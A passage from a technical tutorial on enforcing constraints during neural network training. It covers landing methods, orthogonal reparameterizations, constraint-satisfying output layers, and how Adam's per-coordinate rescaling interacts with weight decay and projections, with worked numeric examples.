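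Hu and colleagues trained networks with exact solutions of this problem, with mostly disappointing results. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, manifold Muon's final loss was higher than that from simply projecting Muon's direction, by 0.026 with blocks of 32 rows and by 0.006 with blocks of 1,024. On the 360-million-parameter model, its loss was 0.013 lower with blocks of 1,024 rows, but higher with smaller blocks. The best tangent direction for a linear approximation of the loss is therefore not always the best for training. One possible reason is that the simpler method evens out the singular values over the whole matrix before projecting, while manifold Muon treats each block separately.

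### Landing methods

Landing methods let the weights stay slightly off the surface and pull them towards it at every step. Ablin and Peyré introduced the idea for square matrices, and Ablin, Vary and colleagues (2023), in *Infeasible Deterministic, Stochastic, and Variance-Reduction Algorithms for Optimization under Orthogonality Constraints*, extended it to rectangular ones. The update is

$$Q \leftarrow Q - \eta\,\big(\mathrm{grad} f(Q) + \lambda\,(QQ^\top - I)\,Q\big)$$

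The first term lowers the loss without changing $QQ^\top$ to first order. The second is the gradient of $\frac{1}{4}\|QQ^\top - I\|_F^2$, an ordinary soft penalty on orthogonality, and $\lambda$ is now a fixed coefficient that sets the penalty's strength. The update needs only a few matrix products.

With an ordinary fixed penalty, the weights settle slightly off the surface, where the loss and penalty gradients cancel. *Retraction-Free Decentralized Non-convex Optimization with Orthogonal Constraints* (2024) points out that the two terms of a landing method's update are perpendicular, so their sum is zero only if both are zero. The weights can therefore settle only where the constraint holds and no tangent direction lowers the loss to first order. *Local Linear Convergence of Infeasible Optimization with Orthogonal Constraints* (2024) names this as the main difference from penalty methods.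 The guarantee holds only while the weights stay within a *safe region* around the surface, which a small enough learning rate ensures.

The pull towards the surface also corrects rounding errors from earlier steps, but some deviation remains while the weights are still moving. On the sphere with $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and tangent steps of fixed length 0.1, the vector's length settles at about 1.024, where the pull removes as much length at each step as the tangent movement adds. This deviation shrinks if the gradient shrinks as training converges. But an update like Muon's keeps its size even when the gradient is small, so the deviation disappears only if the learning rate falls.

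Zeng and colleagues combine landing with such an update in a method called Landom. Its deviation from orthogonality is at most proportional to the learning rate, and lowering the learning rate also weakens the pull. Their second version, Landom+, gives the two terms separate step sizes:

$$Q \leftarrow Q - \gamma\, Q\Omega - \rho\,(QQ^\top - I)\,Q$$

The pull $\rho$ stays fixed while the tangent step $\gamma$ shrinks, so the deviation is at most proportional to $\gamma^2/\rho$. On the sphere, cutting $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the excess in squared length from 0.048 to 0.005 with the coupled rule, and from 0.012 to 0.00012 with separate steps and $\rho = 0.4$. In a test that separated sources in recordings of brain activity, Landom+ ended with less than a hundredth of Landom's deviation.

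Landing and retraction can use the same correction. With $\rho = \frac{1}{2}$, the landing pull is one step of the simplest *Newton–Schulz iteration*, which approaches the polar factor through repeated matrix products. *An Inexact Riemannian Gradient Descent Algorithm on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026) uses a single iteration in place of an exact retraction. The methods then differ in when they compute the correction. On the sphere, applying it after a tangent step of 0.1 leaves an error of 0.000075 in the squared length. A landing method computes it before the step, so the error from the latest step, about 0.01, remains until the next step.

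Zeng and colleagues compared running times on CIFAR-10, using a three-layer network with orthogonal weight matrices. The baseline, Landing-SGD, is a landing method that uses plain stochastic gradients. They also tested a variant of manifold Muon that solves the inner problem with ADMM, which alternates between simpler subproblems.

| Method | Seconds per pass through the data | Relative to Landing-SGD |
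|---|---|---|
| Landing-SGD | 5.25 | 1.00 |
| Landom+ | 5.96 | 1.13 |
| Manifold Muon | 15.72 | 2.99 |
| Manifold Muon with ADMM | 25.08 | 4.77 |

Landom+ matched both versions of manifold Muon in training loss and test accuracy, and all three beat Landing-SGD. Landom+ also had a smaller total squared deviation from orthogonality over the three layers than either version of manifold Muon. This is surprising because manifold Muon retracts at every step. Practical implementations only approximate the polar factor, which may explain the difference.

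These ratios probably overstate how much manifold Muon would slow the training of a large model. The network had only about 400,000 weights, so the optimizer accounted for much of the running time, and the comparison left out the closed-form update, which has no inner loop. Retraction need not be slow either, since Hu and colleagues lost little speed with their polynomial. Landing may still save time when whole matrices have to be orthogonal, but Zeng and colleagues leave tests on large language models to future work.

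## Parameterizations that satisfy the constraint by construction

Projections and retractions have to correct the weights repeatedly. Reparameterization avoids this by training free variables, which can take almost any value, and using a formula to turn them into weights that satisfy the constraint. Any ordinary optimizer can train the free variables, which is convenient because adaptive methods built for particular manifolds do not extend to manifolds in general, as *Adaptive and Momentum Methods on Manifolds Through Trivializations* (2020) notes.

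Averaging checkpoints is also easier, because one can average the free variables and then apply the formula, and the result still satisfies the constraint.

### Weight normalization

Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, write each weight vector as

$$w = g\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}$$

so that $g$ sets the length and $u$ the direction. They train both, which means that the length can still change. To keep it at one, we have to fix $g = 1$, as in the rest of this derivation.

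Suppose $u$ changes by a small amount $\delta$. The part of $\delta$ that points along $u$ only changes its length, and the division cancels that. The perpendicular part turns the vector, but the division shrinks its effect by a factor of $\|u\|$. To first order, $w$ therefore changes by $\frac{1}{\|u\|}(I - ww^\top)\,\delta$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_u L = \frac{1}{\|u\|}\,(I - ww^\top)\,\nabla_w L$$

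This gradient is perpendicular to $u$, because $u^\top w = \|u\|$ and so $u^\top(I - ww^\top) = u^\top - \|u\|\,w^\top = 0$. It is the tangent part of the ordinary gradient, divided by $\|u\|$.

The length of $u$ affects how fast the network learns, although it doesn't change what the network computes. Steps in $u$ are shorter by a factor of $\|u\|$, and a step of a given length turns $u$ through an angle that is smaller by about the same factor. The effective learning rate for $w$ is therefore $\eta/\|u\|^2$. Take $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the gradient $(-1, 0)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, as in the first example. If $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the step turns $w$ by about 0.08 radians. If $u = (3, 4)$, which gives the same $w$, the step turns it by 0.0032 radians.

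The length of $u$ also changes during training. Each plain gradient step is perpendicular to $u$, so by Pythagoras it makes $u$ longer, and a large learning rate makes it grow quickly. If the tangent part of the gradient has a constant length $t$, then after $k$ steps

$$\|u_k\|^4 \approx \|u_0\|^4 + 2\eta^2 t^2 k$$

and the effective learning rate approaches $1/(t\sqrt{2k})$, which no longer depends on $\eta$. With $t = 1$ and $\|u_0\| = 1$, it is 0.0218 after a thousand steps for $\eta = 0.1$ and 0.0223 for $\eta = 1$. This helps explain why Salimans and Kingma found that training worked well over a wide range of learning rates. The argument does not strictly hold with momentum or Adam, though they saw a similar effect there. Weight decay on $u$ works in the opposite direction. It leaves $w$ unchanged but shortens $u$, which raises the effective learning rate.

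On CIFAR-10, weight normalization sped up training but hardly changed the test error, which was 8.46% compared with 8.43% for ordinary weights. Combining it with a layer that subtracts the batch mean from each neuron's input reduced the error to 7.31%, compared with 8.52% for that layer alone.

### Rotations from free variables

An $n \times n$ matrix has $n^2$ entries. The condition $Q^\top Q = I$ imposes one equation for the length of each column and one for each pair of columns, or $n(n+1)/2$ in total. This leaves $n(n-1)/2$ free parameters. A $512 \times 512$ orthogonal matrix has 262,144 entries but only 130,816 free parameters.

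An antisymmetric matrix $\Omega$ has the same number of free parameters, because its diagonal is zero and the entries below it are the negatives of those above. The *matrix exponential* turns it into an orthogonal matrix:

$$Q = e^{\Omega} = I + \Omega + \tfrac{1}{2}\Omega^2 + \cdots$$

Since $\Omega^\top = -\Omega$, the transpose of $Q$ is $e^{-\Omega}$, which is also its inverse. In two dimensions, $\Omega$ is determined by a single angle $\theta$, and $Q$ rotates the plane by $\theta$.

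*Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks* (Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio, 2019) applies this formula to recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and multiply by the same matrix each time. If that matrix stretches or shrinks its input, signals can explode or vanish over a long sequence. The exponential can produce every rotation but no matrix that includes a mirror reflection, because such matrices have determinant $-1$ and no continuous path of orthogonal matrices connects them to those with determinant 1. Computing the exponential takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, but only once per batch, regardless of the number of examples and time steps. The paper reports no noticeable slowdown with 512 units. Rounding errors in $Q$ do not build up, because the network recomputes $Q$ from $\Omega$ each time.

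The *Cayley transform* is simpler:

$$Q = (I + \Omega)^{-1}(I - \Omega)$$

In two dimensions, an entry of size $a$ gives a rotation by $2\arctan a$. A quarter turn needs $a = 1$, but an exact half turn would need $a$ to be infinite. Helfrich, Willmott and Ye (2017), in *Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks with Scaled Cayley Transform*, give an example about a quarter of a degree short of a half turn, which already needs an entry of 447.212. The exponential needs only 3.137. Gradient descent would take very long to reach such a large entry, if it ever did. (The Cayley retraction of the previous section avoids this problem because it applies the transform only to small steps.)

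Helfrich and colleagues multiply the result by a diagonal matrix $D$ of ones and minus ones. For every orthogonal matrix, some choice of $D$ keeps all the entries of $\Omega$ between $-1$ and $1$. But gradient descent can't learn a discrete choice, so they set the number of minus ones by trial and error and keep $D$ fixed. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio object that a fixed $D$ only moves the problem to other matrices. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio found that only the exponential version fully converged when networks had to recall symbols after 2,000 blank steps. But Helfrich and colleagues had reported smooth convergence for their method on nearly the same task. On handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, the largest exponential network reached 98.7% accuracy and the largest Cayley network 98.2%.

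One can also build an orthogonal matrix from reflections. The matrix $I - 2uu^\top/\|u\|^2$ reflects vectors across the plane perpendicular to $u$, and any product of such matrices is orthogonal. *Efficient Orthogonal Parametrisation of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Householder Reflections* (Mhammedi, Hellicar and colleagues, 2016) proves that $n$ factors can produce every $n \times n$ orthogonal matrix, provided the last factor is a sign choice. This takes $n(n+1)/2$ parameters, $n$ more than necessary. Each reflection depends only on the direction of its $u$, so the gradient again shrinks as $u$ grows.

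Using fewer reflections saves time but restricts the matrix. With 16 reflections in 128 dimensions, the matrix leaves at least 112 dimensions unchanged. This restriction doesn't always hurt results. Helfrich and colleagues did worse on a memory task when they raised the number of reflections from 16 to the full 128.

### Distortion far from the base point

*Trivializations for Gradient-Based Optimization on Manifolds* (Lezcano-Casado, 2019) analyses such formulas in a common framework. A *trivialization* is a map $\phi$ from free variables $y$ onto the whole manifold, and training minimizes $f(\phi(y))$. If $\phi$ is smooth and one-to-one with a smooth inverse, it adds no minima or saddle points, and gradient descent on $y$ is equivalent to gradient descent along the manifold with a different measure of distance.

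The exponential has these properties only near its *base point*, the matrix it gives when the free variables are zero. For rotations, they hold as long as every rotation angle is below a half turn. Beyond that, the exponential can create new saddle points and local minima.

A sphere of radius one shows how the distortion arises. Let the north pole be the base point, and let each point on a flat map represent the place reached by walking from the pole in that direction for that distance. World maps centred on the North Pole are drawn this way, which is why they stretch Antarctica around the rim. At distance $r$ from the centre, a small sideways step on the map covers only $\sin(r)/r$ times that distance on the sphere. The chain rule shrinks the sideways gradient by the same factor, so a sideways gradient step on the sphere shrinks by the factor's square. The squared factor is 0.41 at the equator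 and 0.002 at $r = 3$. At $r = \pi$ the whole rim of the map corresponds to the south pole, and the sideways gradient is zero even if the loss still has a slope there.

Lezcano-Casado's remedy, *dynamic trivialization*, makes the current point the new base point every $K$ steps and resets the free variables to zero. With $K = 1$ and plain gradient descent, the method is exactly the tangent step and retraction of the previous section. If the base point never changes, the method is an ordinary reparameterization.

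In a test on predicting the next frame of recorded speech, orthogonal recurrent networks with 425 units had these errors:

| Base point | Test error |
|---|---|
| Identity matrix, never changed | 5.48 |
| Initial matrix, never changed | 1.97 |
| Changed every 100 steps | 1.99 |
| Changed every step | 4.17 |

Starting the base point at the initial matrix produced the improvement, and moving it later didn't help further. The matrix probably never moved far enough from the base point for the distortion to matter, which fits Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio's observation that runs starting in the well-behaved region stayed there. Changing the base point at every step did worse, perhaps because the optimizer's running averages then mixed gradients from different coordinate systems.

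### Letting the singular values change

Orthogonality also fixes every singular value at one, so the matrix cannot amplify some directions and damp others. Yi and Song (2026), in *ManifoldFlow*, relax this by writing

$$W = Q\,S^{1/2}, \qquad Q^\top Q = I$$

where $S$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. Then $W^\top W = S$, so the singular values of $W$ are the square roots of those eigenvalues. For a square matrix, $Q$ has $n(n-1)/2$ free parameters and $S$ has $n(n+1)/2$, which add up to $n^2$. This restores all the freedom that orthogonality removed, and every invertible matrix has this form. The only remaining constraint is a pair of limits on the eigenvalues of $S$, which Yi and Song enforce by clipping. The method is only partly a reparameterization, since $Q$ still moves by tangent steps and retractions.

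In a recurrent language model, learning $S$ lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, from 255.99 to 212.37 with Adam and from 397.05 to 212.54 with stochastic gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, however, learning $S$ lowered the accuracy of a simple network trained with stochastic gradient descent from 51.69% to 48.66%.

Yi and Song update $S$ using the part of the gradient that the tangent projection discards. But on two tasks with tabular data, updates in random symmetric directions came within 0.1 percentage points of the same performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from letting the matrix change its overall scale, which a single extra parameter could do. The main comparisons are only with matrices whose singular values all equal one, so they don't show that either the gradient-based or the random updates beat ordinary weights.

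### Output layers that hold for every input

A formula can also constrain a network's outputs. Familiar examples are the sigmoid, which keeps a number between 0 and 1, and the softmax, which produces positive numbers that sum to one. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, a forerunner of the HardNet++ method mentioned earlier, handle linear limits that depend on the input $x$. If the network proposes $z$ and the output must satisfy $b^l \le Ay \le b^u$, their final layer computes

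$$y = z + A^+\big[\max(0,\, b^l - Az) - \max(0,\, Az - b^u)\big], \qquad A^+ = A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}$$

where $A$, $b^l$ and $b^u$ may all depend on $x$. Since $AA^+ = I$, multiplying by $A$ shows that every violated quantity moves exactly to its limit and the others stay where they were. For example, if the first output must be at least as large as the second, the layer changes $(3, 5)$ to $(4, 4)$. The rows of $A$ must be independent, so there can be no more rows than outputs. Min and Azizan prove that the layer does not limit what the network can approximate, as long as the target function satisfies the constraints.

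The method was tested on a curve that had to avoid certain regions between $-2$ and $2$. All 50 training points lay between $-1.2$ and $1.2$.

| Method | Mean squared error | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.85 | 3.16 |
| Soft penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The penalty applied only at the training points, so it did not constrain the curve beyond them. HardNet's layer applied everywhere, and the limits gave the network information about regions where it had no data. This task probably favours hard constraints more than a task with plentiful data would. Similar layers can correct a robot's actions before it carries them out.

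For nonlinear equations $c(x, y) = 0$, Lastruccio and Schweidtmann (2025), in *ENFORCE*, repeat a linearized projection inside the network until the violation is below a set tolerance:

$$y \leftarrow y - J^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1}\, c(x, y)$$

Here $J$ contains the derivatives of $c$ with respect to $y$. If the output must lie on the unit circle and the network proposes $(0.7, 0.8)$, the error in the squared length falls from 0.13 to 0.0037 after one repetition and to about 0.0000035 after two.

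On a small curve-fitting task, the largest violation was 17.13% of the data's range for an unconstrained network, 7.77% with a penalty and below 0.0001% with ENFORCE's projection layer. The layer added about 6 milliseconds per thousand predictions, though its computation grows with the cube of the number of constraints. If the constraints are linear in the output and the right answer satisfies them, projecting a prediction either brings it closer to that answer or leaves it unchanged. If the constraints are nonlinear, projection can move the prediction further away, so Lastruccio and Schweidtmann use it during training only when it lowers the loss.

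### Where projection layers lose the gradient

Suppose a network's output must lie in the unit disc, and a final layer replaces any proposed output $z$ outside it with the nearest point in the disc, $z/\|z\|$. Weight normalization uses the same formula, so here too the gradient has no component along $z$. This is harmless in weight normalization, where the length is supposed to stay at one, but here the best output may lie inside the disc, and the gradient does not move $z$ inward.

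Let the target be $(0.5, 0)$ and the proposal $z = (2, 0)$. The layer outputs $(1, 0)$, which is too far to the right. But moving $z$ slightly to the left leaves the output at $(1, 0)$, so the gradient is zero and this example contributes nothing to the network's update. At a corner of a polygon, the gradient through a nearest-point layer can be zero in every direction. The gradient through HardNet's layer is also zero for each quantity that exceeds its limit.

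The alternative in Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, maps the whole space into the interior of a convex set. It starts from a fixed interior point $z_0$ and computes

$$p(z) = z_0 + r\big(\|z - z_0\|^2\big)\,\big(q(z) - z_0\big)$$

If $z$ is feasible, $q(z) = z$. Otherwise $q(z)$ is the point where the line from $z_0$ to $z$ crosses the boundary. The function $r$ is positive and rises towards 1 without reaching it, so two different proposals on the same line never give the same output. Schneider and Kuhn prove that the layer preserves some gradient in every direction wherever it is differentiable.

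For the disc, take $z_0 = 0$ and $r(s) = 0.2 + 0.8\,s/(s+1)$, one of the forms they suggest. The proposal $(2, 0)$ now maps to $(0.84, 0)$, and moving the proposal slightly left moves the output left by 0.128 times as much. Training can therefore move the proposal to about $(0.9, 0)$, where the output equals the target.

The layer in this example changes even proposals that were already feasible, so it has to be part of the network during training and cannot simply correct a finished model. Its output also never reaches the boundary, where the best answer lies whenever a limit restricts the solution. A proposal of length 10 gives an output of length 0.992, and the gradient along the line there is only 0.0016 times its usual size.

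In a portfolio test that allowed at most 25% of the money in any of 11 assets, soft-radial projection achieved a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 0.70. Nearest-point projection achieved 0.44, and a method that moves infeasible proposals to the boundary along the line from an interior point achieved 0.60. In a second test, on distributing ride-sharing cars, soft-radial projection served 84% of demand and nearest-point projection served 72%. The boundary method and HardNet also served 84%, although both lose some of the gradient outside the feasible set. Losing some of the gradient therefore does not always hurt performance, and nearest-point projection may have had other problems on this task.

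### The need for a formula

Every method in this section, like the output projections described earlier, needs a formula for what the constraint permits. These methods therefore can't enforce most behavioural properties, such as refusing dangerous requests.

A developer could instead constrain a measurable substitute, such as the score from a harm classifier. A final layer could replace any answer that scores above some limit with a fixed refusal. The limit would then hold for every input, but harmful answers that the classifier missed would still get through.

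The guarantee also holds only while the formula remains part of the network. Anyone who can remove the output layer, or save the computed weights as plain numbers and train those directly, can break the constraint.

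## How Adam's rescaling and memory change each method

Most of the examples so far used plain gradient descent. With Adam, the separate rescaling of each coordinate and the memory of earlier gradients both affect how well a constraint is enforced. Leaving out the bias corrections and $\epsilon$, Adam's step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, D m, \qquad D = \mathrm{diag}\big(1/\sqrt{v_1},\; 1/\sqrt{v_2},\; \dots\big)$$

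As the unit-vector example showed, $D$ can turn a step that respects the constraint into one that does not.

### Penalties and weight decay

Suppose a quadratic penalty pulls two weights toward satisfying $x + y = 0$. Its gradient is a multiple of $(1, 1)$, so under plain gradient descent it moves both weights equally. If $\sqrt{v} = (1, 10)$, Adam turns this gradient into a multiple of $(1, 0.1)$, and the penalty moves $x$ ten times as far as $y$. This rescaling changes the path of training but, without noise, not the points where it can stop, because Adam stays still only where the gradient of the total loss is zero.

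Adam's step does not depend on the scale of the gradient, so Adam also limits how far a penalty can move the weights in one step. Once the penalty dominates the gradient, making it ten times as strong hardly changes the step.

Weight decay shows what happens when a penalty bypasses the rescaling. *L2 regularization* adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss. With plain gradient descent and gradient $g$, this is the same as weight decay:

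$$w - \eta\,(g + \lambda w) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\, g$$

With Adam, the L2 term $\lambda w$ enters the averages along with the rest of the gradient, and Adam divides it by $\sqrt{v}$. Each weight then shrinks by a fraction of about $\eta\lambda/\sqrt{v_i}$ per step. AdamW leaves the decay out of the averages and shrinks every weight by the fraction $\eta\lambda$. For $\eta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\sqrt{v} = (1, 10)$, L2 regularization removes 0.01% of the first weight per step and 0.001% of the second, while AdamW removes 0.01% of both.

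Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* and proved that no L2 coefficient can reproduce weight decay unless the rescaling is the same for all weights. In their image-classification tests, AdamW's test error was about 15% lower in relative terms than Adam's with L2 regularization.

They also work out which loss AdamW would minimize if $D$ were fixed. It stops where $Dg + \lambda w = 0$, or $g_i + \lambda\sqrt{v_i}\,w_i = 0$ for each weight. This is the condition for a minimum of

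$$f(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \sqrt{v_i}\; w_i^2$$

So although AdamW shrinks all weights at the same rate, it in effect puts a heavier penalty on those with large gradients.

### When weight decay acts as a hard bound

In real training $D$ is not fixed. If there is little noise and the gradients settle down, $\sqrt{v_i}$ approaches $|g_i|$, and the stopping condition becomes

$$g_i + \lambda\,|g_i|\,w_i = 0$$

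This holds if $g_i = 0$ or $|w_i| = 1/\lambda$. Each weight therefore ends up either where the loss is flat or at $\pm 1/\lambda$, as it would under the hard constraint $|w_i| \le 1/\lambda$.

For example, suppose the loss is $(x-2)^2$, $\lambda = 1$, and every update has size one before decay and the learning rate $\eta$ are applied. If $x$ starts below 2, the update is $x \leftarrow x + \eta(1 - x)$, and $x$ settles at 1. If the loss is $(x - 0.5)^2$ instead, $x$ settles close to 0.5 despite the decay. Under plain gradient descent with the same decay strength, $x$ settles at 1.33 for the first loss and 0.33 for the second. Decay then acts as a soft penalty, which lets $x$ exceed the limit of 1 with the first loss and needlessly shrinks it with the second.

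The limit also holds during training. If no update exceeds one in size and $\eta\lambda \le 1$, then $|w_{t+1}| \le (1 - \eta\lambda)|w_t| + \eta$, and subtracting $1/\lambda$ from both sides gives

$$|w_{t+1}| - \frac{1}{\lambda} \;\le\; (1 - \eta\lambda)\left(|w_t| - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)$$

A weight that starts inside the limit never leaves, and one that starts outside approaches it exponentially. Xie and Li (2024) point out in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that, inside the limit, sign-only gradient updates with decay are identical to the *Frank–Wolfe* algorithm, a classical method for constrained problems that repeatedly moves part of the way towards the corner of the feasible set where a linear approximation of the loss is lowest. For AdamW itself, they prove that if full-batch training converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum under the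 bound. The proof requires $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$ and a learning rate that never rises but whose sum over all steps is infinite.

Adam's individual updates can exceed $\eta$, however. With the default settings, if a long run of near-zero gradients is followed by equal large ones, $m$ grows much faster than $\sqrt{v}$. The first large gradient moves the weight by about $3.2\,\eta$, and after a dozen of them the step reaches about $6.6\,\eta$. Updates cannot exceed $\eta$ in this way if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$.

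Xie and Li tested the bound on a small transformer with $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$. The largest weight stayed within the bound when both betas were 0.99, when both were 0.999, and when $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. It exceeded the bound with the defaults, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Their analysis explains this failure, since it requires $\eta\lambda$ to be well below $1 - \beta_2$ when the betas differ. With the defaults, $\eta\lambda$ was at least 0.003 and $1 - \beta_2$ was 0.001.

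Language-model training usually uses much weaker decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.1 as the typical value of $\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.001$, $\eta\lambda$ is ten times smaller than $1 - \beta_2$, so the bound should roughly hold. But the bound is then 10, and most weights in a language model are far smaller than that. Noise also keeps $\sqrt{v_i}$ above $|g_i|$, so weights stop short of the bound and the decay acts more like a soft penalty. The hard bound therefore probably has little effect in ordinary training.

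Muon has a similar bound that is more informative about what the network does. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) proves the inequality above for any norm. If the updates never exceed $b$ in that norm, decay brings the norm of the weights to at most $b/\lambda$. Muon's updates have spectral norm one, so the largest singular value of the weight matrix ends up at most $1/\lambda$, which limits how much the matrix can stretch any input. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) credits Sfyraki and Wang with showing that Muon with weight decay is also a Frank–Wolfe method on the set of matrices whose spectral norm is within this limit.

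The limit $1/\lambda$ is constant only if $\lambda$ is. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports steadier weight norms and better models when $\lambda$ falls in proportion to the learning rate. The limit then grows during training, so anyone relying on it has to use its final value.

### Projecting the gradient before Adam

One way to combine Adam with a hard constraint is to remove the gradient's normal part, which would break the constraint, and pass the rest to Adam. For $x + y = 0$, the normal is $n = (1, 1)$. The gradient $(1, -1)$ has no normal part, so projecting leaves it unchanged. With $\sqrt{v} = (1, 10)$, Adam rescales it to $(1, -0.1)$. This vector has a normal part of $(0.45, 0.45)$, which makes up 40% of its squared length (0.405 of 1.01).

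Helcig and Alistarh (2026), in *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds*, bound this leakage. Let $\bar d$ be the mean of the diagonal entries of $D$. Since $n^\top m = 0$, subtracting $\bar d\, I$ from $D$ does not change the result, so

$$|n^\top D m| = |n^\top (D - \bar d\, I)\, m| \;\le\; \|n\|\,\|m\|\,\|D - \bar d\, I\|_2$$

The last term in the product is the largest deviation of any rescaling factor from the mean. In the example, the factors are 1 and 0.1, with mean 0.55, so the bound is $\sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt2 \cdot 0.45 = 0.9$, exactly the amount that leaks. If all the factors are equal, nothing leaks. With many weights, the bound can be much larger than the actual leakage, because it is computed as if the factor furthest from the mean caused as much leakage as possible. The next section reports how much leaks in language models.

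Because of the leakage, a hard constraint still needs a correction after the step. Helcig and Alistarh choose how strongly to compress each part of a language model under a fixed size budget. Adam adjusts scores that determine the probability of each compression level, and the expected size must equal the budget. At each step, they make the gradient tangent to the surface of scores that meet the budget, let Adam take its step, and return to the surface by shifting the scores along a fixed direction by a distance found with binary search. They then make $m$ tangent at the new point and leave $v$ as it is. Researchers call adaptations of Adam to curved surfaces *Riemannian Adam*.

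They also tested the method on a simpler problem, choosing one option from each of many groups while keeping the total cost within a budget. The constraint violation stayed below $10^{-8}$, compared with about 0.1 for Lagrangian methods. On the largest instance, their method came within 1% of the best possible value after 594 steps. The plain Lagrangian method got stuck 37.6% away from that value, and the augmented Lagrangian did not come within 1% in 5,000 steps. An equality constraint requires using the whole budget, which hurts the result when the best choice costs less. For such cases, they add a variable that absorbs the unused part.

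### Projecting the weights after Adam

The simpler alternative is to take an ordinary Adam step and then move the weights to the nearest feasible point. The constraint then holds after every step, but training can stop at a point where the loss could still be reduced without violating the constraint.

Consider

$$\min_{x,\,y}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y = 0$$

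On the line $y = -x$ the loss equals $1 + x^2$, so the constrained minimum is $(0, 0)$. The gradient there is $(-1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to the line, so a plain gradient step from $(0, 0)$ moves straight off the line, and the projection returns the point to $(0, 0)$.

Now let Adam rescale the gradient by fixed factors of 1 and 0.1. From $(0, 0)$ it steps in the direction $(1, 0.1)$, which is no longer perpendicular to the line. The Euclidean projection removes only the perpendicular part, so $x$ increases and training leaves the right answer. It stops where the two rescaled components are equal:

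$$x - 1 = 0.1\,(-x - 1), \qquad x = \frac{0.9}{1.1} \approx 0.818$$

The loss there is 1.67 instead of 1.

The result is worse if $v$ settles at the squared gradient. Adam then uses only the sign of each gradient component, as it also does if it keeps no averages. *A Tale of Two Geometries* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this connection in detail. For every $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, both components of the gradient are negative, so Adam raises both weights by $\eta$, the projection lowers both by $\eta$, and the weights end up where they started. A run that reaches $x = 0.9$ stays there, with a loss of 1.81. It could easily be mistaken for a run that has converged, because the constraint holds exactly and the weights have stopped moving.

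Gradient noise makes this extreme case less likely. If noise adds the same variance to both components, $x = 0$ is again the only stopping point, though the pull towards it is weak when the noise is small. But if the noise is large and ten times as strong in $y$ as in $x$, it almost entirely determines $\sqrt{v}$, and training again stops near 0.818.

Penalties applied outside Adam, as AdamW applies weight decay, have the same problem. With the penalty $50(x+y)^2$ inside the loss, Adam stops at about $(0.005, 0.005)$. If the penalty's gradient is instead subtracted directly from the weights, training with the fixed factors stops at about $(0.818, -0.817)$. A decoupled penalty can therefore nearly satisfy the constraint and still give the wrong solution.

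The error arises because Adam's rescaling gives the normal part of the gradient a component along the constraint surface. Removing the normal part before the Adam step, and also projecting the weights afterwards, avoids the problem. In the example, the tangent part of the gradient at $(x, -x)$ is $(x, -x)$, which is zero only at the correct solution, $x = 0$. With the fixed scaling factors, each step then reduces $x$ by a fraction $0.55\,\eta$.

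This works for any linear constraint $n^\top w = b$. Let $g_T$ be the tangent part of the gradient. The projection can cancel a step completely only if $D g_T = c\,n$ for some number $c$. Then $g_T = c\,D^{-1}n$, and $c\; n^\top D^{-1} n = 0$ because $g_T$ is tangent. The factors in $D$ are all positive, so $n^\top D^{-1} n > 0$, which means $c = 0$ and therefore $g_T = 0$. Interpretability researchers use the same pair of projections to keep feature vectors at length one.

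### Measuring distance as Adam does

One can also leave the gradient alone and change what "nearest" means. *Metric projection* weights each coordinate's squared distance by $\sqrt{v_i}$:

$$\Pi^{D}_S(z) = \arg\min_{w \in S}\; \sum_i \sqrt{v_i}\,(w_i - z_i)^2$$

Adam takes short steps in weights with a large $\sqrt{v_i}$, and this projection also moves those weights less. For linear equations $Aw = b$, the formula from the section on projection becomes

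$$\Pi^{D}(z) = z - D A^\top (A D A^\top)^{-1}(Az - b)$$

In the example, the correction now points along $D n = (1, 0.1)$, the same direction as Adam's step from $(0, 0)$, and cancels that step exactly. From any other point on the line, $x$ shrinks by a fraction $0.18\,\eta$ per step. If $v$ settles at the squared gradient, $x$ shrinks by a fraction $\eta$ per step, so the interval of false stopping points disappears.

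| Method ($x = 0$ is correct) | Fixed factors 1 and 0.1 | $\sqrt{v}$ equal to the gradient's size |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean projection after Adam | 0.818 | anywhere from −1 to 1 |
| Tangent gradient, then Euclidean projection | 0 | close to 0 |
| Metric projection after Adam | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the middle method gets close to zero but doesn't reach it, because sign-based steps keep their full size and jump back and forth across the solution.

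The argument for convex sets carries over from plain projected gradient descent. If $w$ is the metric projection of $z$, then $(z - w)^\top D^{-1}(y - w) \le 0$ for every feasible $y$. At a stopping point, $z = w - \eta D g$. Substituting this into the inequality cancels $D$ and leaves $g^\top(y - w) \ge 0$, the usual condition for a constrained minimum. This condition doesn't depend on $D$, so it doesn't matter that Adam changes $D$ at every step.

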